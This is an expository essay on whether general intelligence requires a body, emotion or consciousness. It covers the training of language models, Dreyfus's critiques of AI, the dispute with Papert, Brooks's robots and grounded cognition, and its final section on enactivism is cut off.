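# Does intelligence need emotion or a body? What large language models show

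## What the older claims say and what language models are

For more than half a century, some philosophers, neuroscientists and roboticists have argued that general intelligence takes more than computation. Some say it also requires a body, others emotion or consciousness. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligence is the skill of a creature with a body and needs. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people decide well only because they feel. Their opponents replied that intelligence requires none of these.

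Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have given both sides of this debate real systems to argue about, as well as thought experiments. The models have no hormones, hunger or hands. Yet as of late 2026, they prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. The older claims may have been wrong, or they may have been about something other than success at tasks, in which case these results do not refute them. Another response, which can be called the borrowing argument, is that language models succeed by reusing the recorded results of embodied, feeling people, so their success does not show that intelligence can do without bodies and feelings.

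### Three senses of "requires"

In its general form, the requirement claim is that nothing can be generally intelligent without some further property, whether a body, emotion or consciousness. Everyone agrees that human intelligence came with bodies and feelings, but the claim covers intelligence of any kind, so facts about people settle it only partly. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi 2026), a lawyer's attempt to catalogue the requirements, lists a property only if any general intelligence would need it, not if humans merely happen to have it. The test is sensible but hard to apply because, as Bakshi concedes, humans have been the only example available for study. A trait that all intelligent people share may be essential to intelligence or an accident of human evolution.

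Another difficulty is that "requires" has at least three senses. In the constitutive sense, the required thing, such as emotion or a body, is part of what intelligence is, just as having two performers is part of what a duet is. A single clear case of intelligence without the required thing refutes a constitutive claim. The case can be hypothetical, as long as its description is coherent, because the claim rules out the very possibility. But it is hard to get people to agree that a case is clear. Someone who holds that intelligence partly consists in having a body will deny that a bodiless system that proves theorems is intelligent, and more theorems will not change that person's mind. The dispute is then about the definition of intelligence, and whether anything supports that person's definition apart from the wish to save the claim.

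On the developmental reading, a system can acquire intelligence only through emotion or a body, much as a person can learn to swim only in water. A swimmer keeps the skill on dry land, so a counterexample would have to be someone who learned to swim without ever entering water. Similarly, suppose a person grew up with an ordinary body, later lost all movement and bodily sensation, and reasoned as well as before. That would count against some constitutive claims about the body but not against the developmental claim. Language models are an awkward test of the developmental claim because they never had bodies but learned from text that people with bodies wrote. Whether this counts as learning without a body is the point at issue in the borrowing argument.

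The practical reading is the most modest. It holds that no feasible design for an intelligent system works without emotion or a body. In the same sense, getting from London to Sydney within a day requires an aeroplane. Another vehicle is conceivable, but nobody has one that works. A thought experiment can't refute this claim, but a working machine would, wherever its builders got their materials. If a system that learned from human writing turns out to be generally intelligent, then a feasible design exists that has no body of its own. A defender who replies that the writers had bodies has moved to the developmental claim.

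### Intelligence, affect, embodiment and the other terms

In this debate, "intelligence" can mean competence or understanding, and a system can have the first without the second. Competence is reliable success at tasks, whatever goes on inside the system. Bakshi's working definition of general intelligence uses this sense: the capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain, given enough time and information. Understanding also requires a system to grasp what its words are about and why its answers are right. A student who has memorised a proof can recite it reliably without understanding any of it.

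Telling the two apart from outside is an old problem. Alan Turing, whose 1950 paper proposed judging machines by their conversation, pointed to the oral examination as the usual way to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, described how the mathematician Bryce Kerr now uses something like this examination for a practical purpose, to work through proofs that AI systems have written. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and returns with questions when he gets stuck. He compared this to asking a human author to explain a paper.

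Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, allows that a model's account of its own behaviour may be a rationalisation after the fact, and adds that the same may be true of people. This is a reason for some caution about such conversations, but an explanation that helps Kerr finish a proof is correct about the mathematics whether or not it describes how the model arrived there. It is evidence that the model has some grasp of the subject, though poor evidence about its inner workings. Rapaport thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. That is reasonable if the question is how society will treat these systems, but it does not help with the requirement claims, which are about what intelligence is and where it comes from.

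Affect means states, including emotions and moods, that mark things as good or bad for a creature and prepare it to act. When a car swerves towards a pedestrian, the pedestrian's heart speeds up, attention narrows to the car and the muscles get ready to jump. Feeling is what such a state is like for the person who has it, as distinct from the bodily or computational process. A functional emotion is an internal state that shapes behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not anything feels it. The term is useful because nobody can observe a machine's feelings directly.

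Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. Some theories use the word in a stronger sense that also requires the body to be one that has to be kept alive. An animal must keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within the range it can survive, a process biologists call homeostasis. A warehouse robot has sensors and motors but no life to maintain, so it is embodied only in the weaker sense.

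Grounding is the connection between symbols and the things they are about. A dictionary explains each word with other words, so a reader who knew none of them could look up entries forever without connecting "cat" to an actual cat. Bakshi raises the worry, taken from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, that the symbols inside language models may likewise connect only to other symbols. Grounding need not involve a living body, since a camera might connect the word "red" to red things.

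Consciousness here means having experiences, such as those of colour or pain, so that there is something it is like to be the system. Feelings are one kind of conscious experience. The word is also used in a weaker sense, for a system's ability to monitor itself. Rapaport thinks an intelligent system must use feedback from its own output to take account of what it is saying, but he notes that this is not necessarily consciousness. A machine can therefore satisfy a requirement for self-monitoring much more easily than a requirement for experience.

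### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next.

Developers start with random weights and a vast collection of text, most of it written by people. At each position in the text, the network assigns some probability p to the token that follows, and the training procedure computes a penalty of −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so it is largest when the network gave the right token a very low probability. The procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over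 trillions of tokens. Learning grammar and common phrases reduces the penalty quickly, but reducing it further requires other abilities. For example, a network does best at predicting what follows "17 × 23 =" in new text if it can multiply.

The resulting system continues text in the manner of its sources, and it may well continue a question with more questions. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers train it on human preferences. People pick the better of two answers, over many pairs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to choose either answer, and if A scores two points higher, they choose it about 88% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so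 that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

Another stage of training rewards correct results on tasks where software can check the outcome. Examples are calculations with known answers, programs that must pass a set of tests, and proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody needs to have written down the solution beforehand, so this weakens the simplest version of the borrowing argument, that a model only repeats what people have already worked out. It does not weaken a better version, because a model that had learned nothing from human text would hardly ever produce a successful attempt.

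Language models are often said to "just predict the next word", which is accurate at one level of description. Rapaport compares it to answering "firing neurons" when someone asks what he is doing while he writes an essay. But the phrase is out of date as an account of how current models are trained. Rapaport adopts a definition on which a language model is trained only to predict strings of text, and this describes current models only after the first stage of training. A finished model still computes probabilities for the next token, but human judgements and successful results have also shaped those probabilities.

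Finally, developers connect the model to tools and let it work as an agent. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes the next command. This loop can run for hours, and large projects run thousands of these agents in parallel.

### What the models lack and what they have

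Nothing in this process produces a living body. The chips a model runs on need power and cooling and could be considered a body of sorts, but engineers look after them. The model does not sense their temperature or act to keep them running, and its work does not depend on doing so. It has no needs in the way an animal needs food. It also does not sense its surroundings continuously. It receives input when a user or a tool sends it, and computes nothing between requests. Its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so what it picks up during a task lasts only as long as the text in its context or the notes it saves to a file.

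Other differences between models and living things have narrowed. Many models now accept images, which software converts into sequences of numbers that the network processes alongside text. An agent also gets feedback from its tools. When a program it has written fails a test, it receives the error message and tries something else. This feedback comes from outside the model and its training text, though mostly from other software. Unlike an animal, however, the agent loses nothing when it makes a mistake.

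It is less clear whether language models have initiative. Rapaport lists eighteen features that an AI system may need for human-like intelligence, including plans of its own and the motivation to act unprompted. He judges that language models lack both and only react. His list relies on observations from 2023 and 2024, and he warns that the abilities of models advance almost daily. An agent that divides a long project into steps and revises them when one fails is planning by any ordinary standard, though a person normally still sets the project's goal.

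### What models could do by late 2026

The clearest evidence of competence comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026 mathematicians at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that 10,000 agents they directed had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that the proof had passed a check in Lean. On 6 October the company released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. On 26 October OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and with it the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859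 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. The human contribution was substantial. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Failure is still common. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count about 4,000 problems behind the 372 results of early October, and 63% of the 372 were full solutions. Models are also weaker at open-ended work, where no program can check the answer.

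That last weakness matters for the requirement claims, which are about general intelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, raised the point the day after OpenAI's October release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of Lean in a field where computers can check the answers, "with no generality whatsoever". The second possibility is hard to reconcile with models that also write software and hold conversations on almost any subject, but he is right that success in mathematics does not establish success elsewhere. A defender of embodiment might go further and say that a body matters less in mathematics than in any other field. However, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, on whom Bakshi relies, argue that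 people build even abstract concepts out of bodily experience. Anyone who turns their account into a requirement on all intelligence cannot treat mathematics as an exception.

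## Dreyfus: intelligence as the skill of a creature with a body and needs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI, separated mathematics from the rest of intelligence. He opened his first attack on the field with a passage in which Blaise Pascal contrasts the mathematical mind, which reasons from exact principles, with the perceptive mind, which has to see a matter at one glance. Dreyfus thought AI researchers had mistaken the mathematical mind for the whole of intelligence.

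Dreyfus came to the subject through his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who told him that computers had made the theories of knowledge he taught obsolete. Brey recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001) that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked, then hired Dreyfus to assess the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Over the next four decades, his target changed from programs that follow hand-written rules to neural networks, and the body, at first a minor point, became central to his argument.

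### The 1965 report

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared such predictions with the results. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he found quick success on simple cases, followed by little progress. Pattern recognition had brought no easy early successes, and he thought further progress in the other three areas depended on it.

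His explanation was that people avoid a difficulty that programs have to face. A program choosing a chess move examines possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and the number of sequences multiplies at every step. Dreyfus called this kind of search "counting out". A human player who thought aloud for Simon's research first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended, and only then worked through what he could do about it. Newell and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, so Dreyfus thought this player could not have found the rook by checking every piece and its defenders. He proposed that the rest of the board stays at the edge of the player's awareness, as the faces in a crowd do when someone looks for a friend, and that this background awareness makes one area look promising.

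Dreyfus's best example of the difficulty is betting on a horse race. A program can consider each horse's age, jockey and past results. But a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and facts like these occasionally decide the race. Nobody can list them all beforehand. A program that tried to check them all would never finish, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss something an intelligent person would notice.

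At this stage Dreyfus's argument was about digital computers and explicit facts. He mentioned in a footnote that the body might be crucial to intelligence, a view he took from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, but he declined to defend it there. His argument already involved needs, however, because which facts are essential depends on a person's goals, and goals depend on needs. Dreyfus observed that people often begin with only a vague sense that something is wrong, and discover what they needed when some action relieves it. If so, a programmer cannot supply the needs as precise data at the start.

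### The chess dispute

Dreyfus reported a single game from October 1960 in which a ten-year-old novice beat a chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw. He wrote of the field as it stood in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Later accounts often give him a bolder claim than he made. The Chess.com article *MacHack Attack*, for example, says he claimed that no program could beat even a ten-year-old.

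In 1967 Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's AI group, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves, according to *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, a page of the game archive Chessgames.com. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives the program's rating that year as 1400, the level of a good high-school player. When a newsletter reprinted the game with his remark about amateur chess as the only comment, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

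Dreyfus was right about that sentence, but he had made predictions elsewhere in the report. He called the machine's limits in chess "only a practical objection" because chess is finite, so a computer could in principle calculate every line of play. In practice there are too many lines, so programs use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discard unpromising moves and score positions. Dreyfus thought this approach was limited in principle. Whether a piece is in danger depends on the other threats on the board and the stage of the game, and some of these factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program with a crude definition of danger plays crudely, and a complete definition would be circular. He did not say how well a program could play before it reached this limit, but he suspected that the limit was near. Seven years later, in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus 1972), he wrote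 that Greenblatt's program seemed to have stopped improving, as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It scored positions crudely compared with a grandmaster's judgement, but it examined about 200 million of them a second. The circle did not stop it because it could play out the threats and check the results, without a complete definition of danger. Dreyfus was wrong about how far heuristic search could go in chess, but Deep Blue's method did differ from a person's, as his account of human players implied.

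### Papert's reply

Papert (1968) had answered Dreyfus at length in an MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing him of getting his facts wrong and of knowing nothing about the technical issues. The tone is abusive, but several of the arguments are good. One is about the horse race, from which Dreyfus had concluded that a machine that leaves out some facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert answered that the same is true of any human, since nobody considers everything. He called this kind of mistake the "superhuman human" fallacy, because it compares real machines with people who miss nothing.

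Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus had classed draughts (checkers) as a game that computers can master, and chess as one that they can manage only to a small extent. Papert took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in draughts and 30 in chess. A program that looks six moves ahead then faces about 7⁶ (118,000) sequences in draughts and 30⁶ (729 million) in chess, a large difference but still one of degree. Human draughts players also seem to take in the whole board at a glance, yet a program had already beaten a former Connecticut champion. Papert added that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of a single decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity could do. This last objection has held up best, since today's language models depend on enormous amounts of computation.

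Papert also warned against treating introspection as evidence of how the mind works. A clear blue sky looks uniform, although the retina that receives its light is a mosaic of separate cells. This weakens any argument based on how chess players describe their own thinking.

These points show that Dreyfus had not proved a limit, but the methods of the 1960s still did badly with common sense. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus relate in their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that Terry Winograd, who had written one of MIT's most famous language programs, lost faith in the approach and went on to teach Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. The systems that did learn to handle everyday language are neural networks, descendants of the perceptron, which Papert and his colleague Marvin Minsky had attacked in a 1969 book.

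### Four assumptions behind early AI

In his 1972 book, Dreyfus traced the optimism of AI researchers to four assumptions. The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as on-off switches. He had objected in 1965 that neurons also combine signals of graded strength. The psychological assumption, as Brey explains it, is that human intelligence consists of manipulating symbols according to formal rules. The epistemological assumption is that formal rules that hold in every context can express whatever people understand, even if people do not think by following them. The ontological assumption is that the world, as far as people can know it, consists of separate and definite elements.

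A language model's success does not depend on the biological assumption that brains are digital. It does not need the psychological assumption either, because nobody writes rules of thought for it and it may work quite unlike a person. Its use of tokens does not bring back the ontological assumption. Tokens are separate and definite, but they are pieces of text rather than of the world, and the network computes what each one contributes from the tokens around it.

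The epistemological assumption is harder to classify. Developers do not have to write down what people know, which was the task Dreyfus thought hopeless. But a finished model is a fixed set of numbers with a procedure for combining them, and it reproduces much intelligent behaviour. Language models therefore rely on a weak form of the assumption, that some computable procedure can reproduce the behaviour. Dreyfus conceded nearly this much in 1965, when he accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including the brain. He objected that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. He also denied that such a simulation would reveal rules that people follow. A developer today can agree with him on this last point and still think that a machine needs no body.

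### The relevance regress

In 1973 Minsky proposed that programs should organise their knowledge in "frames", data structures that each represent a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party. The top levels of a frame contain what is always true of the situation, and the lower levels have slots for the details, with default values for whatever the program has not observed. The defaults for a birthday party might include a cake, candles and presents.

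Suppose a household robot uses frames, and a child arrives at the door with a wrapped box. With the birthday-party frame in place, the robot can infer that the box is probably a present and that the colour of the child's shoes does not matter. But first it has to recognise that there is a party. Only a few of the thousands of facts about the house, such as the balloons and the row of small coats, identify the occasion. To pick out those few, the robot needs another frame for recognising situations, and then some way of selecting that frame. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, described this as "a regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts".

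Minsky expected that a few million facts about objects and their functions would supply common sense. Dreyfus replied that more facts would not help, because the real problem was knowing which ones mattered in a given situation. The frame problem in its narrow sense (unrelated to Minsky's frames) is the part of this relevance problem that concerns change. When something happens, a program has to work out which of its stored facts may now be false, without rechecking all of them.

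The regress is a strong argument against a program that does everything by consulting explicit descriptions. But it arises only if choosing a frame is the same kind of operation as using one. A process that responded to the whole scene at once, without looking anything up, would avoid it. Dreyfus thought human perception was such a process, but it does not follow that only a creature with a body can have one. A neural network that has learned from examples to recognise parties also classifies a scene without first choosing a frame. Whether networks can recognise what matters as flexibly as people do is an empirical question.

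### Skill and care

Dreyfus argued that skill ends the regress for people. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) he and Stuart described five stages from novice to expert. Novices follow rules about features that anyone can pick out. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named. After hundreds of hours on the road, the driver has met many kinds of situation and responds to each as a whole, without consulting the rule. Experts see what to do. If someone asks for their rules, they may recite the ones they learned as beginners, which no longer describe what they do.

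The brothers thought that common sense was a skill of this kind. In their 1988 essay, they suggested that a child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years learns to recognise typical cases and respond to them. The child may have no theory of physics, even an unconscious one, so there may be no theory for a programmer to write down.

Skill explains how people recognise what matters, but not why anything matters to them. To explain that, Dreyfus turned to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued that people are already engaged in things they care about, so their surroundings strike them from the start as useful, threatening or in the way. They don't first perceive neutral objects and then attach values to them. A hammer, for example, makes sense through its relation to nails, building and the skill of using it, and someone absorbed in the work responds to all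 this without thinking about the hammer. Dreyfus gave the example of a teacher who ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom, attends to the marks on the blackboard, and feels drawn to open the windows when the room gets too warm. A programmer could store the rule "open the windows above 25 degrees", but a computer following it would not feel the discomfort that makes opening them appropriate.

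In the same paper, Dreyfus found a possible mechanism in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on the rabbit's sense of smell. A hungry rabbit sniffs until it finds food, and the more the food satisfies its need, the more its neural connections strengthen. When it later meets a similar smell, activity across the whole olfactory bulb, a part of the brain that processes smells, settles into a stable pattern, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Freeman called these stable patterns attractors. He concluded that each pattern reflects what the smell has meant for the rabbit, and found that learning a new smell shifts all the other patterns. On this account, the rabbit's past successes and failures have already changed how it responds to the world, so it has no store of neutral facts to search for the relevant ones.

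This account plausibly explains how a rabbit avoids the relevance problem, though Dreyfus admitted that it was a very long way from human intelligence. The rabbit's needs affect the mechanism only by determining how much the connections change. Training an artificial network also changes its connections according to a measure of success, but engineers choose the measure, and the network suffers nothing when it does badly. To support the claim that intelligence requires needs, Dreyfus had to show that this difference limits what a network can learn. He came closest to showing this in the 1988 essay.

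### Neural networks and the human sense of what is appropriate

By 1988 researchers had revived neural networks, and the brothers welcomed them with reservations. A network that behaved intelligently after training on examples would show that intelligence does not need a theory of the world, as Dreyfus had long argued. But they suspected that networks, too, would fail at common sense.

Their argument begins with generalisation. A network has to respond sensibly to new cases, but any set of examples can be extended in many ways. The sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number is double the one before, and with 14 if the differences are 2, 4 and 6. Most people share a sense of which answer is simpler and more reasonable, and intelligence tests rely on it. A network that gives an unexpected answer may have generalised well by a different standard.

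Designers could build the human standard into a network by choosing an architecture that rules out the generalisations they do not want. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that such a network displays its designer's intelligence for one context and lacks the common sense to adapt to others. Alternatively, the network could learn from its own experience which responses are appropriate. For that, they thought, it might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain. It would also have to share "our needs, desires, and emotions" and have a humanlike body, with similar movements, abilities and vulnerability to injury, because which responses are appropriate depends on what a creature needs and has to avoid. For example, a creature that fire cannot hurt has no reason of its own to group a hot stove with a bonfire rather than with a refrigerator.

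The Dreyfus brothers held that a network needs a body if it is to learn humanlike associations from its own experience, but not if it is "taught to make associations that have been specified by its trainer". Summaries of Dreyfus tend to omit this condition.

Language models are mostly taught, through words that people wrote and replies that people preferred. No trainer specifies the associations one by one, but the standard comes from people with bodies and needs. A model that talks sensibly about hot stoves therefore does not refute the 1988 claim. Training on tasks with checkable results is closer to learning from experience, because the model learns from its own attempts. But the trainer still decides what counts as success, and the validity of a proof, for example, does not depend on anyone's needs.

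The brothers' doubts about taught networks have held up less well. They expected that a network restricted to a designer's idea of the right responses would fail outside the context its designer had in mind. That was reasonable in 1988, when a typical network learned something like the relationships in a family tree. It does not fit language models, which handle subjects and combinations of subjects that no designer listed. The brothers considered two sources for the human standard, a designer's definition and a shared body, but a vast record of human responses is a third. If a network can learn the standard from such a record, the claim about learning from experience may still be true, but it no longer implies that a machine without a body must lack common sense. A defender can reply with the borrowing argument that the standard still came from embodied people. That is correct, but the model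 may have the standard even though it came from them.

The essay ends with the stronger claim that, if Heidegger and Wittgenstein are right, intelligence has to be motivated by purposes in the organism and by goals it picks up from its culture. This is close to a constitutive claim, on which a system without purposes of its own would not be intelligent however well it performed. The argument from generalisation does not support this claim, because it is about how a system acquires a standard. The support has to come from Heidegger's account of care, but that account describes how people experience their surroundings, and extending it to every possible intelligence would take a further argument.

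### From having a body to modelling one

In 2007 Dreyfus criticized the robots built by Rodney Brooks, which used their sensors in place of an internal model of the world, because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. He thought a computer model of the brain based on Freeman's work might do better. But he argued that things would be significant for it only if its programmers included a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background, and he saw no chance of that happening.

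In 1988 the network had to have a humanlike body, but in 2007 a sufficiently detailed model of one was enough. The later requirement is weaker, since simulated needs in a simulated body might satisfy it. It also fits Dreyfus's earlier view of artificial bodies. In the preface to the 1972 book, the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger quotes him as seeing no reason in principle why people could not construct "an artificial embodied agent" from components sufficiently like our own.

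The 2007 paper does not repeat the exception for taught networks, but its subject is narrower. Dreyfus was asking how to build a machine that learns to act intelligently in our world because things in it matter to the machine. He answered that, in practice, the design needs a model of the human body, which nobody will be able to supply. Language models are designed differently and produce much of the behaviour he was trying to explain, but this does not settle whether anything matters to them.

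### Predictions open to test

Behaviour alone may never show whether things matter to a machine. But Dreyfus also made or implied claims about what machines would be able to do, and evidence can count for or against those.

- In 1965 Dreyfus put guessing riddles, translating ordinary language in context and recognising varied or distorted patterns in a class of activities for which he listed the suitable kind of program as "None". He added that machines capable of them could not be digital computers. Current AI models do all of these things on digital computers, so this prediction has failed.
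- He expected chess, go and the harder kinds of theorem proving to yield to programs only to a small extent. This has failed too. Programs have beaten the best human players at both games, and models now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.
- The horse-race example implies that a program will miss an unusual fact that turns out to be decisive, such as the jockey's quarrel, when nobody has told it to look for one. A tester could bury such facts in long files and count how often models notice them. Papert's objection applies here, so the comparison should be with how often real people notice them.
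- The 1988 essay implies that a taught network will break down outside the contexts its trainers planned for. The range of tasks that language models handle counts against this, but the best test would use kinds of task that were absent from their training.
- The essay also implies that a network without human text, examples or ratings to learn from will not come to generalise as people do unless it has humanlike needs and a vulnerable body. Language models cannot test this. An experimenter could train two networks in the same simulated world, give only one of them a body that can starve or suffer damage, and compare how each sorts new cases with how people sort them.
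- The 2007 paper implies that no machine will learn to cope with everyday human surroundings without a detailed model of a body like ours. A robot that managed unfamiliar homes as well as people do, and had no such model, would refute it.

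## Embodied cognition: thought built on sensing, acting and staying alive

Researchers use the phrase "embodied cognition" for at least three ideas, and someone can accept one without the others. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that engineers should build intelligence up from perception and movement. Psychologists who study grounded cognition argue that human concepts reuse the brain systems for seeing, touching and moving. Enactivists argue that only living things have a point of view from which anything matters, because they have to keep themselves alive.

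### Brooks: the world as its own model

A classical AI program works on a description of the world. For a puzzle about a monkey and some bananas, the description might list a box, the bananas and which one is above the other. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, objected that the right description depends on the task, since a program that had to decide whether the bananas were rotten would need different facts. Whoever writes the description has already decided much of what is relevant. Brooks wanted to connect machines directly to their surroundings through sensors and motors. A robot that can look again hardly needs a stored description, because "the world is its own best model", always up to date and complete in every detail.

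His group at MIT built a robot called Herbert that wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from desks. Herbert ran on separate "behaviours", each of which linked some sensors to some motors, and a network that settled conflicts between them. No central program held a plan. One behaviour used a laser to find can-shaped objects and drove the wheels until the arm faced the can. The arm's own behaviours checked whether the wheels were turning and started the arm's search when they stopped, so the driving behaviour did not send the arm a message. Once sensors on the hand had located the can, the arm moved the hand until there was a finger on either side. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made them close, and the arm pulled back. No part of the robot relied on events happening in a particular order, so a person could put a can straight into its hand and the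 remaining steps would follow as usual.

Brooks accepted some internal models, but critics thought he rejected them all, partly because he called his best-known paper *Intelligence without Representation*. A later historical review with the same title quotes his protest that he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". His group's robot Toto made maps. Whenever it recognised a new landmark, such as a corridor, one of its behaviours became the marker for that place, and links between neighbouring markers let the robot find a route.

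But Herbert was unreliable, and there is no record of it completing a whole retrieval without a fault. Engineers who used the same approach found that new behaviours interfered with how older ones worked, so a small change could force them to redesign the whole controller.

Brooks also argued from the timetable of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, whereas people have had writing for only about 5,000 years. He inferred that the hard part of intelligence is sensing and moving well enough to survive, and that language and reason are "all rather simple" once a creature can do that. The timetable supports the first claim better than the second. Many animals have sensed and moved skilfully for hundreds of millions of years, but only one lineage has developed mathematics, so mathematics cannot follow easily from those skills.

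Machines have since acquired these abilities in the opposite order. In a January 2026 post, Brooks wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around a cluttered home and handle even a single step, which children of three or four do easily. Later that year, AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Brooks was right that movement is harder to engineer than it looks, but machines did not need to master it before they could reason. They may still have depended on bodies indirectly, because people with bodies wrote their training text.

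In the same post, Brooks repeated a distinction he had drawn in 1991 between situated and embodied machines. A machine is situated if its current surroundings directly influence what it does. It is embodied if it has a body whose actions immediately change what it senses. A robot that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning after someone throws it into the air is embodied but not situated. A robot face that chats with a person and responds to how they talk and move is situated but hardly embodied. Brooks thinks companies now train robots as if they were only situated, like characters in a video game, and ignore forces and inertia.

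Much of what Brooks wanted agents to get from the world may require only situatedness, not a body. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to his papers, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments in which to study complete agents. Language-model agents, which have no bodies, now work in such environments. When an agent rereads a file before editing it, instead of relying on an earlier summary, it is using the environment itself as its model.

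### Grounded cognition and its experiments

Brooks's claims were about how to build machines, while grounded cognition is a theory of human concepts. On the older view, the brain converts what a person sees and feels into abstract symbols and thinks by manipulating them. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou objected that nobody had explained how this conversion happens. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) discusses this difficulty, which Barsalou called the transduction problem. He proposed that the brain skips the conversion, and that thinking about a lemon partly means re-enacting seeing, holding and tasting one.

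Abstract concepts are harder to explain this way than lemons. To explain them, Lakoff and Johnson rely on systematic metaphors, as Bakshi notes. For example, English speakers say that prices rise and fall, and anyone who has watched a pile grow has seen it get higher as more is added.

In 2002, the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak published one of the best-known experiments in this field. Participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand either towards the body or away from it. Some sentences described movement in one of these directions, such as "Open the drawer" (towards) and "Close the drawer" (away). People answered faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described. The same happened with sentences about giving someone information, where nothing physical moves. Glenberg and Kaschak concluded that people understand sentences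 partly by preparing to act.

In 2022 Richard Morey and colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, reported repeating one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, with the method and analysis fixed in advance. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero. Glenberg continued to defend the wider theory. In April 2022 he and Cameron Jones gave a talk titled "Language Comprehension Requires Affordances", which is listed in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022). Affordances are the actions that an object makes possible, such as sitting on a chair.

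Other findings have lasted better. After reading that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, people are quicker to recognise a picture of an eagle with its wings spread than one with its wings folded. Rolf Zwaan and Diane Pecher repeated this kind of experiment online in 2012 and found the effect again. So readers seem to picture what they read about, at least when they expect to see a picture next. Brain scans also show activity in motor areas when people read words such as "kick". But people might imagine kicking after they have understood the word, in which case the activity is a result of understanding rather than part of it. Even if human concepts consist partly of re-enacted experience, other minds might store theirs differently.

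### Enactivism: why anything matters

Enactivism goes back to *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. Thompson developed it further in *Mind in Life* (2007). The theory starts from a single cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell produce its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough for the reactions to continue. If either fails, so does the other, and the cell dies. Varela and his teacher Humberto Maturana called this kind of self-production autopoiesis.

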